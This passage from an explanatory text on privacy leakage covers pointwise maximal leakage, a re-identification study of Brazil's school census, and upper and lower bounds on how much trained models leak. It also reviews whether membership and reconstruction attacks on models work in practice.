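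The lower ratio of 5.5 doesn't make the release safe, because it still lets an attacker's chance of naming a person's group rise from 12.5% to 68%. Even exact answers couldn't produce a ratio above 8, because the attacker starts with one chance in eight. Zhao and colleagues therefore call a DP guarantee vacuous, in PML terms, once ε reaches log(1/α). A PML limit of log(1/α) is equally vacuous, because a release with no noise satisfies it.

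### Designing a mechanism for a PML limit

A designer can also start from a PML limit and look for the most useful mechanism that meets it. Unlike a DP mechanism, that mechanism may give an output zero probability under some secrets but not others. The zero makes the DP ratio infinite, as in the earlier comparison with LDP, but PML divides by the output's overall probability, which is positive as long as some secret can produce the output.

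The mechanism in *Worst-Case Utility Privacy Mechanism via Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Song and Oechtering, 2026) rules out the worst errors by giving zero probability, for each secret, to a fixed number of the least useful outputs. It picks one of the remaining outputs with equal probability. The largest ratio of an output's probability given a secret to its overall probability is then 1 divided by the total prior probability of the secrets that can still produce that output.

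In one example, the secret is how many of six people have some property, and each count from 0 to 6 is equally likely. The penalty for publishing a wrong count is the squared error, plus 1 if the count is too low.

| Outputs excluded for each count | Largest ratio | Worst possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 37 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 17 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 |

In simulations, Song and Oechtering adapted randomised response and another standard DP mechanism to the same PML limits. As the limit loosened, neither mechanism's worst penalty changed, because every count could still lead to every output.

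Avoiding large errors has two drawbacks. With two outputs excluded, an attacker who sees a published 0 learns that the true count is at most 2, which matters if ruling out a secret could do harm. And the mechanism publishes the true count only one time in five, since it is no more likely to publish the true count than any other allowed output. The design also assumes that the designer knows the prior exactly.

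### Fifty million school records

Some agencies publish microdata, a file with one row per person, after removing the names. Inep, a Brazilian government agency, did this every year for the country's school census, which has about 50 million students and 90 attributes. When a new privacy law took effect, Inep asked researchers to measure the risk. Alvim, Fernandes and colleagues (2022) did so with gain functions in *Flexible and scalable privacy assessment for very large datasets*.

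Because the file was already public, it counts as the attacker's prior knowledge. The output is whatever the attacker then learns about a student from other sources, such as a birthday or a school. In re-identification, the secret is which row belongs to the student, and in attribute inference it is the value of a sensitive field. Both attacks use the exact-guess gain.

With this set-up, nobody has to write out a table of probabilities for 50 million secrets. The program sorts the students into groups that share the same known details, and the posterior vulnerability follows from simple counts:

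- **Re-identification.** The attacker picks a row at random from the student's group. A group of n students contributes n × 1/n = 1 expected success, so the success rate is the number of groups divided by the number of students.
- **Attribute inference.** The attacker guesses the most common value in the group. The success rate is the sum of the counts of these values over all groups, divided by the number of students.

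Alvim and colleagues ran both attacks on the 2018 census for all 2,047 combinations of 11 details that an attacker might know, which took 40 hours on a machine with two processors. These are the results for an attacker who knows a student's full date of birth and school:

| What the attacker guesses | Success before | Success after | Students for whom the answer is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which row is the student's | 0.000002% | 89.93% | 81.13% |
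| Whether the student has a disability | 97.56% | 99.69% | 99.31% |
| Whether the student uses public school transport | 81.75% | 98.82% | 97.42% |

The leak for disability is serious, even though the ratio is only 1.02. Before the attack, the best guess for every student is "no disability", which is wrong for the 2.44% who have one. Afterwards, the attacker is wrong about only 0.31% of all students. Even if all those errors concern disabled students, the attacker correctly identifies at least 87% of disabled students, or about a million people. A gain function that rewards only the correct identification of a disabled student would reveal this leak.

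The last column can mislead too. Alvim and colleagues included it because officials found it easiest to understand, but it counts an attacker who is 99.99% sure the same as one who is 0.01% sure. In their example, a job agency infers from the data that one candidate has a 30% chance of having a disability and another has a 5% chance. The agency can discriminate against the first candidate without being certain about either.

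Publishing the census every year increased the risk, because a permanent code linked each student's rows. An attacker who knew only a student's city, school and stage of education could pick the right row in the 2014 file 4.25% of the time. Knowing these details for each year from 2014 to 2017 raised the success rate to 45.60%.

Inep has since removed the older censuses from its website and changed how it publishes new ones, according to a project page by Gonze. In 2025, *Riscos de Privacidade em Dados de Saúde*, by Gonze, Lemes and colleagues, applied a similar method to Brazil's public records of outpatient treatment. Its attacker knows these details about only one target, whereas the attacker in the school study knows them about everybody. The formula for attribute inference is the same because the file shows how many people share the target's details. In some cases, the attacker could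 infer sensitive attributes with over 90% accuracy for almost 30% of the records.

### Upper and lower bounds for trained models

Nobody can sort all the possible outputs of a neural network's training into groups, so researchers bound the leakage from above and below.

Upper bounds come from the noise added during training. They hold for every attack, including ones not yet invented, but they may be far too high. The limits on advantage, RAD and the Bayes capacity of DP-SGD in earlier sections are all upper bounds of this kind. How high a bound is depends partly on the proof. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, a standard analysis gives a bound of more than 99 percentage points on how far an attribute inference attack can beat its baseline. A more detailed analysis lowers the bound to 73 points, and *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks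 in Differential Privacy* lowers it to 52. Its bounds also let developers train with about 20% less noise at the same stated risk, which raised the accuracy of some models by up to 18 points.

Lower bounds come from running attacks. An attack is a rule that chooses a guess w(y) for every output y, and the posterior vulnerability is the expected gain of the best such rule. Any particular attack therefore satisfies

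expected gain of the attack ≤ V_g(X|Y).

A successful attack proves that leakage is at least as large as the attacker's measured gain, apart from sampling error. Models trained without privacy noise usually have no useful upper bound on leakage, so attacks are the only evidence of how much they leak.

### Learning the best guess from examples

A researcher who can run a system repeatedly but can't see inside it can estimate leakage by choosing secrets, recording the outputs and looking for the best guess of the secret from each output. The oldest method counts how often each secret leads to each output. It fails if the system has many possible outputs. Suppose a program ignores the secret and prints a random six-digit number. After 1,000 runs, almost every number recorded has appeared only once, so each number appears to identify its secret, although the program leaks nothing.

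Testing the guesses on new runs exposes this error, but most of the new outputs will be missing from the records. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) therefore uses nearest-neighbour rules, which guess the secret that produced the most similar recorded outputs. As the number of runs grows, the error rate of these rules approaches that of the best possible guess. They need far fewer runs than counting if similar outputs tend to come from the same secret, and some also handle continuous outputs.

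F-BLEAU covers the exact-guess gain. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020) extended the idea to other gain functions by changing the training data. In the survey example, the attacker gains 5 for identifying a diseased person and 1 for identifying a healthy one. Out of 1,000 respondents, about 75 diseased and 225 healthy people report "diseased". Copying each diseased person's example five times changes these counts to 375 and 225, so an ordinary classifier trained on the new data learns this attacker's best guess after that report, which is "diseased". The classifier's average gain on new respondents estimates the posterior vulnerability of 1.05. For other gain functions, each example (x, y) becomes a set of examples (w, y), one for each guess w, with weights proportional to g(x,w).

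In experiments, this method did about as well as counting for systems with few possible outputs and better for systems with many. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate for every system from a fixed number of runs, because unseen outputs might follow a different pattern.

For trained models, each run means training a whole network. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) used 64 extra models for each assessment with LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack on membership. LiRA reduces each model's response to a record to a single number, which makes the estimation feasible but discards information. Because post-processing can't increase average leakage, even a perfect estimate from that number would only be a lower bound on the full model's leakage.

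Auditors have found methods that need less computation. One that Preen and Smith describe needs only one training run. The auditor leaves a random subset of records out of the training data, then tests whether an attack can distinguish them from the records used in training. In another method, the auditor trains a second model on separate data to predict how confident the target model should be about each record if it wasn't in the training data. This method may work badly for unusual records, which have few similar records for comparison and often face the highest risk.

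Preen and Smith look for signs of leakage in a network's weights, without running an attack. In small networks trained on images and tables, the stable rank, a measure of how many dimensions a weight matrix effectively uses, correlated strongly with LiRA's overall success. That could help a secure research centre decide which models to check first. But a stable rank that predicts low success for LiRA doesn't rule out leakage that LiRA would miss.

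### Do attacks on models work in real conditions?

In November 2025, Domingo-Ferrer argued that most published attacks on models are less effective in practice than the literature suggests, for four main reasons:

- **Certainty.** A target can plausibly deny being in a sample of the population, and if the training data cover everyone, membership is no secret. The attacker also learns a sensitive field for certain only if all the matching records have similar values.
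- **Overfitting and cost.** Attacks work best on overfitted models, which memorise their training data and do badly on new data. In a review of many attacks, none combined reliable results and a reasonable cost against an accurate model that wasn't overfitted.
- **Search.** Reconstructing a record with 64 bits of unpredictability by testing every possibility is as hard as finding a random 64-bit encryption key.
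- **Confirmation.** An attacker who produces a plausible face or sentence usually can't check whether it was in the training data.

Domingo-Ferrer concludes that differential privacy, which can reduce a model's accuracy by ten points or more, may often be unnecessary. But Domingo-Ferrer concedes that language models are far more vulnerable to membership inference on fine-tuning data, which is used in a later stage of training and is often a smaller, specialised dataset.

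The demand for certainty is the weakest part of this argument. The job agency profits from a 30% estimate, and if nine of ten matching records list "cancer", an insurer can use that even if the tenth does not. For the census, Abowd and colleagues likewise count an inference as a breach of confidentiality if its accuracy is well above that of statistical guessing, and the improvement "need not be infinite".

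A different objection concerns which people an attack exposes. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) studies an attack that ranks reconstructed census records by how likely they are to be correct. The highest-ranked records are also the most common, so they identify hardly anybody, and the ranking misses the rare records that could. The exact-guess gain doesn't show this problem, because it gives a correct guess the same score whether the record is common or rare. A gain of 1/P(x) would score common records much lower. The objection is weaker against the census attack by Abowd and colleagues, which was accurate even for people who differed from most of their neighbours.

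The other three reasons also have answers. Preen and Smith cite a 2019 study by Nasr and colleagues, which found that gradients can reveal membership even in models that do well on new data, and that the degree of overfitting predicts this leakage poorly. The argument about search applies only to attackers who test one possibility after another. An informed adversary can calculate the missing record of a linear regression directly, however many bits it contains. Some guesses are also easy to confirm. For example, someone who extracts a password from a model can try to log in with it.

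Domingo-Ferrer's argument is stronger for ordinary text that appears only once in a large language model's training data. Even the computationally intensive attacks described in an earlier section identified few such documents at a low false-positive rate, though they did much better on documents that appeared several times.

### When an attack fails

A failed attack shows only that one way of guessing didn't work. In the earlier experiment with twin language models, the attack based on a compression program did barely better than chance, but comparing the two models worked far better on the same documents. An auditor who had run only the compression attack might have concluded that the model leaked almost nothing.

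There is no general limit on how much an attack can underestimate the true leakage. Suppose a program encrypts each password with a fixed secret key and prints the result. A classifier trained on a million examples would find no pattern and do no better than chance on new passwords. Yet each output corresponds to exactly one password, so if the key leaks in ten years, an attacker can use it to read every password published until then. Similarly, once a company has released a model's weights, it can't protect them against better attacks that researchers invent later.

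Small tests also give little evidence about rare successes. If an attack fails on all 100 of its targets, its true success rate could still be about 3%. For a secret that an attacker could otherwise guess one time in a million, that rate would be 30,000 times the attacker's chance without the attack.

A claim that leakage is low therefore needs an upper bound, and the gap between that bound and an actual attack's success rate limits how much better another attack could do. In the earlier DP-SGD experiment with ten candidate images, the attack's success rate came within about five percentage points of the bound, so no future attack under the same assumptions can do much better.
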